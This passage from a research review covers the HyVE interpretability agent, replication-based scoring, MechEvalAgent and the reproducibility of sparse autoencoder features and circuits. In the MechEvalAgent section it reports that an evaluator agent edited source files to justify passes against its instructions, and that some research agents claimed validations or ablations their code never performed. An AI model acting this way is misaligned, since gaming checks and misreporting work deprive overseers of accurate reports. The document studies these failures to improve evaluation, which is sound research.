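The agent, HyVE, receives the circuit and some examples of the model's inputs and outputs, but no description of the task. For each component, it plans an observation and writes code to carry it out, with up to five attempts if the code fails. It then states a hypothesis and designs and runs an intervention to test it. If the result is ambiguous or contradicts the hypothesis, HyVE proposes a new hypothesis that takes the failure into account. After three unsuccessful hypotheses, it keeps the last as a tentative answer. It sees the five tags only after it has worked through every component, so they cannot narrow its hypotheses.

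HyVE, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, began its analysis of the letter-counting model by comparing the layer 0 MLP's outputs for different letters. The output for x was about 2.65 away from the others, which were within 0.07 of one another. HyVE hypothesised that the MLP marks whether each token is an x, and accepted this after the patching test described earlier. It correctly tagged the MLP as an indicator and correctly described the task as giving the proportion of tokens so far that are x.

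Head 2 in layer 1, which averages those marks, was harder to test. One plan was to replace the head's output with its average and check whether the effect varied with the running fraction. This can show that the head contributes to the fraction, but not how it weights the positions, so it would miss the error described earlier, HyVE's claim that the head gives extra weight to each x. A short calculation would have exposed that error. For the input c, x, a, a head that gave x twice the weight of each other letter would produce 2/4 at the last position, where the correct output is 1/3. The circuit has no later component to correct this.

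### How often HyVE was right

Khan and colleagues ran HyVE with three commercial models and one smaller open model. The table also gives the results when they removed the validation stage and kept HyVE's first hypothesis for each component:

| Measure | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3-Coder 30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag accuracy | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| Description quality | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
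| Task accuracy | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.25 |
| Code that ran without error | 0.52 | 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| Description quality, no validation | 0.45 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.24 |
| Task accuracy, no validation | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.24 |

The tag scores are less impressive than they look because a component's type narrows down its tag. In this benchmark, indicators, mappers and combiners are always MLPs, and aggregators and routers are always attention heads. Tagging every MLP as a mapper and every head as an aggregator, without examining any of them, would be right for 104 of the 163 components, an accuracy of 0.64. Qwen scores barely higher than that, while Claude, at 0.79, makes about two-fifths fewer errors.

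Task accuracy measures whether HyVE worked out what the whole circuit does, but the example inputs and outputs may be enough for that without understanding the circuit. Description quality is the best measure of explanation. A judge gives each description 0 if it is wrong, 1 if it is partly right and 2 if it is right, and the researchers rescale the average to run from 0 to 1. The description of the letter-counting head that included the false claim about weighting was partly right, so it got a 1. Even the strongest models had rescaled averages below 0.6.

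Two language models, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, graded the descriptions of components and tasks separately, and the lower grade counted. To check the machine grades, two people graded the output of all four models for 17 components from ten tasks, without knowing which model had written what. Cohen's kappa measures agreement, with 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for complete agreement. Kappa between the two people was 0.83 for component descriptions and 0.96 for task descriptions. Kappa between the lower human grade and the lower machine grade was 0.76 for components and 0.80 for tasks, so the machine grades are a reasonable substitute for human ones on this benchmark.

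Both judges were also among the models under test, which makes it possible to measure whether they favoured their own work. The GPT judge scored GPT's task descriptions at 0.73 and Gemini's at 0.85. The Gemini judge gave 0.67 and 0.90. The formula for bias between two models that score each other gives

(0.73 − 0.67) − (0.85 − 0.90) = 0.11

so each judge was somewhat more generous to itself. For component descriptions the same calculation gives −0.03, which is no sign of favouritism. Taking the lower grade keeps either judge from raising its own model's score, and both judges ranked the four models in the same order on tasks.

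Most of HyVE's description score comes from its first hypothesis, which is based on observation alone. Removing the validation experiments lowered description quality by only 0.07 for Claude, 0.06 for Gemini and 0.01 for the other two models. Task accuracy fell more, by 0.10 for Claude, 0.14 for Gemini and 0.03 for GPT. GPT's drop could easily be noise, because task accuracy varied with a standard deviation of up to 0.05 in three repeated runs on 31 of the tasks.

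These explanations are expensive compared with feature labels. Running the whole benchmark cost $148 with Claude and $34 with Gemini, or about 90 and 21 cents per component. Paulo and colleagues estimated that one-shot labels cost $200 per million, so 21 cents would pay for about 1,000 of them.

### Where the runs failed

The commercial models' initial hypotheses were rarely the problem. An author checked whether each hypothesis for the 17 components followed from what HyVE had observed, and all three commercial models averaged 1.94 out of 2. Qwen averaged 1.41 because it often began with a vague observation and added unsupported details. In a spam-detection model, an agent observed only that an MLP was strongly active and that a few neurons dominated, yet it hypothesised that the MLP combined information from earlier tokens.

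The test proposed for that hypothesis was weak too. Patching the MLP and disabling one neuron could show that the MLP mattered for detecting spam, but not that it combined anything. Human raters scored such plans by whether they would test the hypothesis as stated. GPT-5.4's plans averaged 1.71 out of 2, Gemini's 1.41, Claude's 1.24 and Qwen's 0.71. These averages are rough, because the raters agreed much less on plans (a kappa of 0.37) than on descriptions. But the two language-model judges, which scored all the plans, ranked the four models in the same order.

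GPT-5.4 had the best plans, but nearly half of its attempts to run code failed, so it left more components without a supported hypothesis than the other two commercial models did. Claude, which had weaker plans but more reliable code, left the fewest. Common errors across the four models were arrays of the wrong shape, incorrect calls to the software library, and positions off by one because of the special token at the start of each input. Some scripts also failed to return a result in the required form. A hypothesis counts as supported if HyVE accepted it, but HyVE can accept a false detail that its test doesn't cover, as it did with the letter-counting head.

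Without a fixed procedure, an agent may skip testing. Khan and colleagues gave 31 of the tasks to Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, running on the same Claude Sonnet 4.6. It intervened on the model in only 15 tasks, relied on observation in 12, and in the other four guessed the task from the examples without loading the model. Its task accuracy was 0.767, the same as HyVE's on those tasks, but its component tags and descriptions were worse. A reader who saw only the description of the task could not tell which answers rested on an experiment.

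### From small constructed models to Llama 3 8B

The constructed models allow exact scoring, and their circuits are unlikely to appear in the agents' training data. But the models are small, and each component has one clear job. Khan and colleagues therefore also tried HyVE on Llama 3 8B, which learned to add three numbers through ordinary training. Earlier work had located a circuit for prompts of the form A+B+C= but had not described each component's role, so the researchers used their own interventions to work out reference descriptions for ten components.

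Five of the ten are attention heads that carry the three numbers to the final token. Head 21 in layer 16, for example, puts 98% of its attention from the final token on the first number, and disabling it cuts accuracy from 100% to 19%. One main head carries the third number, with two others as backups. Four of the other components seem to contain the answer but have almost no effect when disabled, and the researchers kept them in to see whether an agent would notice.

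Head 1 in layer 16 is the weaker of the two backups. HyVE, running on Claude, first hypothesised that this head was a main carrier of the third number. Disabling it had no effect, so HyVE rejected the idea and proposed that the head takes over when the other two are missing. It then disabled all three, and accuracy fell sharply. A one-shot explainer could easily have stopped at the first hypothesis, because its only evidence would have been the head's attention, which does favour the third number.

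Three people rated the descriptions, and the majority decided:

| Model | Correct | Partly correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 2 | 7 |

Gemini had the best descriptions on the constructed models and by far the worst on the Llama circuit. It often assumed that the model needed a component because the component's output pointed towards the right answer. The last MLP's output points towards the right answer more strongly than that of any other MLP in the circuit, but disabling it lowers accuracy only from 100% to 99%. The constructed models contain few such misleading components, because their training discourages anything outside the circuit from contributing. Someone who used the benchmark to choose an agent for Llama could well have picked Gemini.

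Claude and GPT-5.4 scored higher on Llama than on the constructed models. With half credit for partly correct descriptions, Claude scored 0.90 on Llama, compared with 0.58 on the benchmark. The Llama grade was the majority verdict of three people, which is more lenient than the benchmark's lower of two grades. The heads in this circuit also give unusually clear evidence, because several of them attend almost entirely to one number. The benchmark score is therefore not a reliable upper or lower bound for larger models. The Llama result also covers only ten components. Even if they were independent, eight correct answers out of ten would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 50% to over 90%.

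In both settings, HyVE received a circuit that researchers had already located. In ordinary use, an agent would start from search results that may have missed components or included irrelevant ones, and neither experiment measures how often the agent would notice these errors. The constructed models are more useful for finding specific weaknesses, because the researchers can see which part of an explanation is false and whether any of the agent's tests could have revealed the error.

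## How can an agent's findings be checked where no answer key exists?

Models trained on ordinary text have no source program that specifies what each part does, so the nearest thing to an answer key is an explanation that human researchers have already published. In replication-based evaluation, an agent studies the same model and is scored on how closely its findings match the human ones. In March 2026, Haklay and colleagues built a test of this kind and then examined what its scores measure.

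### Matching an agent's findings to published ones

The six circuits come from earlier papers. Two perform indirect object identification (IOI), one in GPT-2 small and one in Pythia-160M, and a third performs the Greater-Than task. Of the other three, one completes acronyms, one recalls the colour of an object in a list, and one tracks which object is in which box. The circuits have between 8 and 64 components. The original researchers had sorted each circuit's components into two to seven groups and described what each group does.

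The agent, which ran on Claude Opus 4.1, received the circuit's components and 20 example prompts. It studied one component at a time, at the token position where that component acts. It could inspect attention weights, run activation patching, and use the logit lens, which converts a component's output directly into scores for the tokens in the vocabulary. It averaged 4.5 rounds and 14 tool calls per component. Claude then grouped the components by comparing their descriptions, without running more experiments.

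For comparison, Claude also described each component in a one-shot pipeline, using results from the same tools. The pipeline's patching results came from randomly chosen prompts, whereas the agent could design its own.

GPT-5 served as judge. It read each machine-written description and picked the human description that fitted it best. A component counted as correct if GPT-5 picked the group that the original researchers had put it in. The researchers scored the descriptions of whole groups with

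accuracy = (1/m) Σⱼ cⱼ / |Kⱼ|

where m is the number of groups the system produced, |Kⱼ| is the size of group j, and cⱼ is the number of its components for which GPT-5's choice was right. Suppose the agent puts the three name mover heads of the IOI circuit together with the two heads that work against them, and GPT-5 matches the group to "name movers". Three of the five heads are then correct, so this group scores 0.6. A further score compares only the groupings, without the descriptions or the judge.

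Both systems came fairly close to the human accounts, though neither matched them consistently. The agent did about as well as the one-shot pipeline, so designing its own experiments did not reliably improve these scores.

Some of the scores are also easy to get. In the box-tracking circuit, 40 of the 64 heads belong to one group, so giving every head that group's description would score 63% on components. In the Greater-Than circuit, one group contains all the MLPs and the other all the attention heads, so sorting the components by type would reproduce the human grouping exactly. Token position can also reveal a head's group. In GPT-2 small's IOI circuit, only the previous-token heads act at the word right after the first mention of the repeated name.

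### When the published label is doubtful

An agent can disagree with the human account without being mistaken. An earlier paper described head 2.6 of the Pythia IOI circuit as a previous-token head, which attends to the token just before the current one. The agent's experiments did not consistently show this pattern. Haklay and colleagues checked the head on 150 texts from the Pile, a large general text collection, and found that the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases.

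The original paper described the head's role in IOI sentences, whereas the Pile contains many kinds of text, so the label "previous-token head" isn't simply false. But a reader who took it as a general description would be wrong more often than right. An agent that reported this inconsistency would lose points under replication-based evaluation.

The box-tracking circuit has a larger problem of the same kind. A typical prompt reads "The apple is in Box F, the computer is in Box Q ... Box F contains the", and the model should answer "apple". The original paper labelled 40 heads "value fetchers", meaning that they find the right object and copy it to the end. Haklay and colleagues tested all 40 on 500 prompts. Only 12 gave the right object the most attention in more than half of the prompts. Head 15.5 did so in 90% of cases and head 14.13 in 2%. For head 24.5, the logit lens ranked a wrong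 object highest 66% of the time.

The label may still be true of the 40 heads as a group, since a group can retrieve the right object even if many of its members are unreliable. But the evaluation applies the label to each head separately. An accurate description of head 24.5 would probably not match "value fetcher", so it would count as an error.

The judge may also make the opposite error and accept a description that differs from the human account in an important way. The agent reported that head 9.9 attends to the person who is not acting. In the published account, earlier heads steer head 9.9 away from whichever name appears twice. These descriptions agree on ordinary IOI sentences, where the person acting is also the one named twice. They differ on a sentence such as "Mary was tired and Mary was thirsty, so John gave a drink to". The agent's rule selects Mary, while the published mechanism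 would steer attention away from her. A judge that only has to choose among six group descriptions would probably still pick "name movers" and count the agent as correct.

Scores for the final answer also don't measure how a system reached it. Unlike the one-shot pipeline, the agent could test its hypotheses on new sentences. Haklay and colleagues consider this a key advantage, but their scores don't reflect it. A description also loses no points for a claim that no experiment supports, as long as the judge can match the description as a whole.

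### Memory and informed guessing

Claude may also have known some of the answers beforehand. Haklay and colleagues asked it to describe the IOI circuit from memory, without experiments or web access. In the answer they print, Claude assigned 16 of the circuit's 18 heads to the right groups. It left out the two heads that lower the probability of the right name and added two wrong entries to the list of heads that detect repeated names.

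GPT-5, the judge, had also memorized parts of the circuit, though less accurately. It correctly identified heads 9.6 and 9.9 as name movers, but it labeled two other heads as previous-token heads when they actually detect repeated names.

None of this was obvious from the agent's work. Claude never mentioned that it recognised the task, and most of its explanations did not use the original paper's terms. In one exception, the one-shot pipeline described head 9.9 as implementing a "name mover" pattern. Both systems also made mistakes on the IOI circuit, which a reader could easily have taken as evidence that they did not know it.

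An agent can also guess well without having memorised anything. When the researchers asked about the box-tracking circuit, Claude said in every run that it didn't know of one. It then described how such a circuit would have to work, with some heads linking each object to its box, others carrying that information forward, and later heads finding the relevant box and copying its contents. This broadly matches the published account, but Claude suggested that retrieval would happen in layers 8–11, while the published value fetchers are in layers 14–29. A judge that compares only descriptions of function would miss this error.

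Researchers have explained few circuits in this much detail, and most of those do simple, familiar things, so an agent has only a small range of plausible answers to guess from. The problem will probably grow, because newer models have had more opportunity to learn from these papers and discussions of them.

To find out whether the agent used its evidence at all, Haklay and colleagues corrupted the results of its IOI experiments. They shuffled the numbers in each result and mixed the shuffled version with the real one:

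result shown = (1 − α) · real result + α · shuffled result

At α = 0 the agent sees the real data, and at α = 1 it sees only noise. Both systems were tested at α = 0 and at six levels from 0.5 to 1, with three random seeds. Accuracy hardly changed up to about α = 0.7, then fell substantially.

The fall rules out the simplest form of cheating, in which Claude recites the published roles regardless of the experimental results. The flat part of the curve is harder to interpret, because Claude may have relied on memory once the data became unclear, or the data may still have been good enough to use. If a head puts 0.81 of its attention on the recipient in sentences of 15 tokens, then at α = 0.7 the recipient still gets about 0.29 on average, compared with about 0.05 for any other token. Noise creates a false peak in a different place in each sentence, so someone who compares ten sentences could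 still find the pattern.

The test also doesn't rule out that memory helped with clean data. The agent had instructions to base its conclusions only on experimental results. An agent that follows them will abandon a remembered answer when the results contradict it, but the same memory could still help it choose between hypotheses when the results are real. Circuits that nobody had described before the model's training ended would better test what an agent can find out for itself, though it would still have the advantage of guessing well on any simple task.

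### Swapping the weights of two heads

Haklay and colleagues also propose a score that doesn't require a human-written explanation. If two attention heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should hardly affect the model's output. Exchanging the weights of heads that a system has grouped by function can therefore measure how wrong the grouping is, even if nobody knows what the functions are.

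An attention head has two parts that the researchers can swap separately. The query and key matrices (KQ) determine which tokens the head attends to. The value and output matrices (OV) determine what it copies from those tokens into the residual stream. The distance between heads h₁ and h₂ is

dist(h₁, h₂) = ½ [ √JSD_KQ(h₁, h₂) + √JSD_OV(h₁, h₂) ]

Each JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the model's normal next-token predictions and its predictions after the swap. Swapping the KQ parts can give a very different result from swapping the OV parts. In the IOI circuit, for example, the name movers and the heads that counteract them attend to the same names but have opposite effects on the output. Swapping their KQ parts might give a JSD of 0.05 and swapping their OV parts 0.35, for a distance of 0.20.

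The researchers measured the distance between every pair of heads in a circuit on 40 prompts. They then scored each grouping by its average silhouette, a standard measure of how well separated the groups are. For one head, it is

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

where a is the head's average distance to the rest of its own group and b is its average distance to the nearest other group. If a is 0.10 and b is 0.25, s is 0.6. A score near zero means the head is about as close to another group as to its own. Random groupings tend to score below zero, because b always refers to whichever other group happens to be closest.

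| Circuit | Random | Human | Agent, average | Agent, best | One-shot, average | One-shot, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.12 | −0.08 | 0.21 |
| IOI, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.00 | 0.09 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.30 |
| Coloured objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| Box tracking | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 | −0.09 | −0.08 |

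Human groupings scored well above random ones on all five circuits, which is some evidence that the distance reflects function. Machine groupings usually scored between the human and random ones. On box tracking, the largest circuit, even the best machine grouping scored far below the human one. The human grouping for coloured objects scored only 0.02, so either the published groups are not very distinct or the distance does not capture what distinguishes them.

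The best scores do not show that the machines beat the experts, because each system produced 15 groupings per circuit and one could score well by luck. On acronyms, the agent's scores averaged −0.02 with a standard deviation of 0.17, and the best of 15 independent draws from such a distribution would be about 0.28.

A high silhouette could still help a researcher choose among several runs, if groupings with higher silhouettes tend to be better. Haklay and colleagues tested this by comparing each grouping's silhouette with how closely it matched the human grouping. The rank correlation was 0.74 for IOI in GPT-2 small and between 0.32 and 0.51 for three other circuits, but only 0.03 for IOI in Pythia. The low Pythia result may be partly because four of the seven human groups in that circuit contain a single head, which has no partner to swap with.

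Swapping heads tests only how the agent grouped them. If the agent correctly grouped the three name movers but described them as heads that detect punctuation, the silhouette score would be the same. Two heads may also seem similar because neither has much effect on the output, so swapping them changes little. And two heads in distant layers could do the same job but read their input in different forms, so a swap would disrupt both.

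The researchers applied the method only to attention heads. It could not have scored the Greater-Than circuit because all of that circuit's heads belong to one group. They present the method as a proof of concept that leaves several of the problems unsolved, including the neglect of the research process.

### Rerunning the experiments

MechEvalAgent is an AI agent that reviews interpretability research by running the code as well as reading the report. Xiaoyan Bai and colleagues presented it in February 2026 in *The Story is Not the Science*, a paper listed at ICML. In *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, a 2025 talk about an earlier version, Chenhao Tan argued that the bottleneck had shifted from getting agents to run experiments to reviewing and trusting the results.

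Tan gave examples of problems that a reader of the final report would miss. One agent claimed to have validated a circuit, but its code only checked whether each component was on the list it had received as input. Others reported ablation studies, which involve disabling part of the model, but their code contained none.

MechEvalAgent takes a plan, the code, a guide to the code and a report as input. Bai argues in a post about the project that agents should also keep a record of their detours, which show whether they revised a hypothesis when the evidence went against it. Papers by humans usually leave detours out.

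The evaluator, which runs on Claude Code, uses a checklist covering coherence, reproducibility and generalizability. For coherence, it checks whether the code follows the plan and whether the results support the conclusions. For reproducibility, it checks whether the code runs and gives the same findings again. A fresh session of the same model repeats the work from the plan and code without seeing the report, so it can't copy the conclusions. For generalizability, it checks whether a finding also holds on a new example or in another model. A single success is enough to pass, which is much weaker evidence than finding the same result repeatedly across seeds and models.

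The researchers tested MechEvalAgent on 30 research outputs. Agents produced 20 of them, half by trying to replicate known results and half by studying open questions such as how a model represents sarcasm. The other 10 were code repositories from published human research. Over 90% of the 30 failed at least one reproducibility check, and 80% failed at least one coherence check.

These figures may make the research look worse than it is, since one minor failure is enough to count against a whole output. All 20 agent outputs and four of the ten human repositories (24 of 30 in total) failed the check for error bars or other measures of uncertainty, so this check alone could account for the 80%. One of the code checks penalises repeated blocks, which are untidy but don't make a result wrong. Human work passed 79% of the individual checks and agent work about 75%, so the agents did only slightly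 worse on this checklist.

Some individual failures were serious. An agent trying to replicate the IOI circuit concluded that its evidence "strongly supports" the hypothesis, although the circuit retained −4.2% of the model's performance. The researchers suspect that the agent relied on its memory of the published finding. Another agent, studying unanswerable questions, claimed to have found an important circuit, but disabling it did only 0.73 times as much damage as disabling random components. In an acronym study, a correlation of 0.66 was computed from only the first 20 examples, which a reader couldn't have known. The correlation on the full dataset was 0.72, so the error made the result look slightly worse.

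### How far to trust the evaluator

Human reviewers applied the same checklist and found 87 failures. MechEvalAgent caught 67 of them (77%) and reported 51 that the humans had not. Some of these 51 were real problems that the reviewers overlooked, as in the acronym study, but others came from different readings of the checklist. For example, MechEvalAgent and the humans agreed only 30–40% of the time on whether code was redundant.

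In one of the 20 failures that only humans found, an agent studying multilingual instructions reported that a neuron had a support value of 0.13 across the whole task, when the figure came only from the translation part. In another case, a human reviewer wrongly criticised an agent for switching to a larger model without justification. The code switched only if the first model failed to load.

Overall agreement with human reviewers was above 80%. But most checks end in a pass, so two reviewers who each passed about three-quarters of them at random would agree more than 60% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this chance agreement, is roughly 0.5, well below the 0.76 between human and machine graders of HyVE's component descriptions.

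Agreement dropped to about 45% when the evaluator couldn't execute code, and it failed far too many outputs, especially on replication and generalizability. This supports having evaluators run the code, although part of the drop was unavoidable because a reviewer who can't rerun an experiment can't confirm that it replicates.

The human comparison is weak because the few annotators were also authors of the paper, and only one person reviewed each output. Their agreement with MechEvalAgent may partly reflect a shared understanding of the checklist, which their own team wrote. Without a second reviewer for each output, we don't know how often two people would have agreed, so it is unclear whether 80% agreement is good or bad. Independent review would be slow, since each evaluation took a person 2.2 hours on average. MechEvalAgent usually took less than 30 minutes for agent-generated work and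 about an hour for human repositories.

In early runs, the evaluator sometimes edited the source files to justify a pass, although its instructions forbade this. Stricter instructions made this less common but did not stop it. The evaluator also tended to avoid negative verdicts and to pass ambiguous cases. Taking the majority verdict of three runs raised agreement with humans to 89%, but repetition cannot correct a bias that all three runs share. Tan acknowledged in his talk that his team did not know how to evaluate the evaluator.

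Even a flawless rerun would not expose HyVE's false claim about the letter-counting head, because a test that doesn't cover the claim would give the same result again. The coherence checks test whether each conclusion has support, but the result depends on the evaluator's own judgement.

### Checking predictions instead

Researchers can also test an explanation by what it predicts. Barez and colleagues note that an account based purely on a model's behaviour can be valuable if it lets people predict what the model will do in held-out cases. Researchers can check those predictions by running the model, so they don't need a published explanation to compare against.

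Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, used this idea to test interpretability tools. Their system, CHIVE, looks for unexpected behaviour in language models and explains it by editing the prompt. If removing a sentence makes the behaviour disappear, that sentence was probably part of the cause. Other agents then predicted the results of such edits. Agents with tools for reading the model's internal activity did no better than agents that only read the transcript.

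This counts against the tools more than against agents, and only for questions that changing the prompt can answer. A description of a single attention head may be correct even if it doesn't help anyone predict the effect of deleting a sentence from the prompt.

Predicting the result of the edit has no direct use, because anyone who can run the model could make the edit and see what happens. Karvonen and colleagues accept this and defend the test as a stand-in for questions whose answers nobody can check. For example, in its safety reports on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic uses interpretability tools to investigate whether a model suspects it is being tested without saying so. A tool that fails on checkable questions of the same form is less trustworthy on these. Success would be weaker evidence, because the causes that matter in the hard cases may be ones that no change to the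 prompt would reveal.

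## Do the same findings come back with another seed, method or model?

Rerunning an agent's code shows whether the same experiment gives the same result. Other researchers can build on a finding only if it also holds after changes that should make no difference, such as a new random seed or another search method. Suppose one team labels a feature "legal citations", and a second team trains its own dictionary on the same model. If the second dictionary has no such feature, the second team can't reuse, test or correct the label, even if it was accurate.

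### Two dictionaries from the same data

A number called the seed determines the random parameter values that training starts from. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two autoencoders with 32,768 features each on one MLP of Pythia 160M. The two training runs used the same eight billion tokens in the same order and differed only in the seed.

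The order of features in a dictionary is arbitrary, so the researchers paired up features across dictionaries. They used the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average cosine similarity. They ran it once on the encoder directions and once on the decoder directions. A feature counted as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings and both similarities were at least 0.7.

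Two autoencoders trained with different seeds shared only 42% of their features. The researchers then trained seven more with new seeds, and about 35% of a typical autoencoder's features still had no counterpart in any of the other eight. This share fell more slowly with each added seed, and the best-fitting curve levelled off above zero. On Llama 3 8B, two autoencoders with 131,000 features each shared 30%. The overlap was lower when autoencoders had more features or allowed more to be active at once, and higher with longer training. It was also higher for an older type of autoencoder that penalises total activity than for TopK autoencoders, which keep only the k largest activations at each token.

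Features shared across seeds had better label scores on average, but many features found with only one seed also scored well, so a high score doesn't guarantee that a feature will come back with another seed. One single-seed feature had the label "Abbreviated country name in United States Supreme Court case citations" and a detection score of 0.87. Its assigned partner in the other dictionary responded to single characters inside longer words, and the two features' directions were almost unrelated.

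Whether the same features come back also depends on the amount of training data. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared dictionaries trained on 5 to 50 million tokens with a reference trained on 500 million. At 50 million tokens, the dictionaries reconstructed the activity of Gemma 2 2B almost as well as the reference did, and label scores did not consistently improve with more data. Yet by the same strict definition of a shared feature, one type of autoencoder shared only 2.2% of its features with the reference at 5 million tokens and 28.9% at 50 million. Checking only reconstruction and label scores would have missed most of this difference.

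Under a looser definition, which requires only that a feature have the same partner in both pairings, however dissimilar their directions, the figures were 67% and 83%. But features matched this way can have very different meanings. In one pair, the first feature responded to medical topics such as cancer and the second to mathematical expressions and code.

Even these figures may be too high. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues print, both features have the same index number. With over 16,000 features in a dictionary, this would be very unlikely if the runs had started from different random values, so some of the overlap probably comes from shared starting values. Paulo and Belrose raise a similar concern about Gemma Scope, Google's public collection of dictionaries. All of its autoencoders started from one seed, which may explain why other researchers could match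 features between layers so well.

### Splitting and absorption

Changing the size of a dictionary also changes its features. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, inserted features from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. Some improved the smaller dictionary's performance, which showed that it had been missing information. Others could only replace existing features that behaved similarly.

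Leask and colleagues then trained a second autoencoder on the feature directions of the first, and found that many features in a large dictionary break down into combinations of features from a smaller one. Small dictionaries are therefore incomplete, and the features of large ones are often not basic units. They suggest choosing a dictionary size that suits the task, or looking for basic units another way.

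In feature splitting, several specific features in a larger dictionary replace one general feature in a smaller one. For example, a small dictionary might have one feature for the days of the week, and a larger one might have a feature for each day. The old label then matches no single feature in the larger dictionary, but a researcher who knows which seven features belong together can still apply it to the group.

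Feature absorption is harder to repair. Paulo and Belrose cite an example from Chanin and colleagues in which one feature stands for words that start with L and another for the token "lion". Both should fire on "lion", but the general feature may not. Training rewards the autoencoder for using few features, so if the direction for "lion" already includes "starts with L", the "lion" feature can represent both. The label "starts with L" then describes the general feature correctly for most words but not for "lion". In another dictionary the exceptions may be different words, because they depend on which words have features of their own.

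Absorption is probably not the main reason seeds disagree. Paulo and Belrose note that absorption gets worse with longer training, while the overlap between their seeds increased.

### Single features and the subspaces they share

Comparing two dictionaries shows that a feature is missing from one of them, but not how often it would return. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, with 16,384 features each and different starting values. They estimated how likely each feature is to reappear:

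p̂ = (number of other dictionaries that contain a similar direction) / 95

A direction counts as similar to the feature if their cosine similarity is at least 0.7. The researchers call a feature stable if p̂ is at least 0.95 and unstable if p̂ is at most 0.05.

About 52% of features were stable, 10% were unstable, and the average feature reappeared about 75% of the time. These results are better than those for Pythia, but they come from a different model and a smaller dictionary. Gerasimov and colleagues also compared only decoder directions.

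The features that disappear also matter less. Unstable features fired on 0.18% of tokens on average, and stable ones on 0.44%. To allow for this difference, the researchers switched off four times as many unstable features as stable ones, but this still did much less damage to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions than switching off the stable ones. More training reduced the share of unstable features, but the share levelled off at about 8% even with ten billion tokens. The older type of autoencoder had almost no unstable features, but at similar sparsity it explained 83% of the variance in the model's activity, compared with 89% for TopK.

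Many unstable features may be different ways of dividing up the same part of the model's activity. Suppose that one dictionary has three features with directions φ₁, φ₂ and φ₃, all at right angles, and that another dictionary has these three instead:

ψ₁ = (2φ₁ + 2φ₂ − φ₃)/3, ψ₂ = (2φ₁ − φ₂ + 2φ₃)/3, ψ₃ = (−φ₁ + 2φ₂ + 2φ₃)/3

Both sets span the same three-dimensional space. But no ψ has a cosine similarity above 0.67 with any φ, so all three features would count as missing.

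Real dictionaries show signs of this pattern. The main directions among one seed's unstable features describe another seed's unstable features almost as well as the ones they came from. Gerasimov and colleagues also built artificial data from 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. Autoencoders recovered the other 80 almost perfectly with every seed, but the features they learned in the plane reappeared with another seed only about a quarter of the time.

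The finding that subspaces recur is weaker than it may sound. The unstable features in GPT-2 spread over about 60% of the available dimensions, as measured by effective rank, so knowing that they stay within that space rules out little. The researchers also don't claim that all unstable features arise in this way. And the usual kind of label can't describe a subspace, because a subspace doesn't activate on some texts and not others.

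When the researchers repeated the experiment on a GPT-2 with random parameters, the share of stable features fell sharply, but labels could still get high detection scores. Reappearance therefore distinguished the trained model from the random one, which label scores had failed to do.

### Several circuits for one behaviour

Circuits have a similar problem, and researchers can count the alternatives when the network is small enough. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They tested every possible circuit in the network and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly on their own.

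Each of the 85 circuits had many possible explanations. The researchers tried to interpret every neuron as a logic gate and kept all the interpretations that fitted the activity. They found an average of 535.8 per circuit, or about 45,500 in total. One reason there were so many is that the cutoff between "on" and "off" can be set at different levels of activity. Suppose a neuron's activity is 0.1 when both inputs are 0, 0.4 when one of them is 1, and 0.9 when both are. The neuron computes "or" if everything above 0.2 counts as on, but "and" if only values above 0.6 do.

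Interventions did not identify a single algorithm for XOR. As in MIB's test of addition, the team also started from a candidate algorithm and used patching to look for neurons that hold its intermediate steps. They tried two algorithms, and both passed perfectly, with a total of 159 possible placements of their steps among the neurons.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations found by starting from circuits rose from 38 to 910,000. Training one network on several logic functions at once reduced the number, up to about four functions. A language model learns far more than four tasks, so its parts may have fewer competing explanations than those of a network with spare capacity. But Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. They acknowledge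 that language models may behave differently, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at larger scale needs to show why.

They also ask whether explanations need to be unique. Physicists use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which make the same predictions in different terms. An explanation that predicts behaviour or helps control it may be good enough without being the only one. But uniqueness matters for combining findings. If one team reports that a neuron computes "or" and another that it computes "and", a third team can't use both results in a larger account, even if each is consistent with every test so far.

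### Circuits from resampled prompts

In a language model nobody can list all the circuits, but researchers can repeat a search with slightly different data and compare the results. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat a circuit as an estimate from a sample, like the result of an opinion poll. Each edge e has a true importance, which is its average effect over all the prompts that could show the behaviour:

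μₑ = E[S(e, x, x_corr)]

Here S is the effect of patching the edge on one normal prompt x and its corrupted version x_corr. A search estimates μₑ from a limited number of prompts and keeps the edges with the highest estimates.

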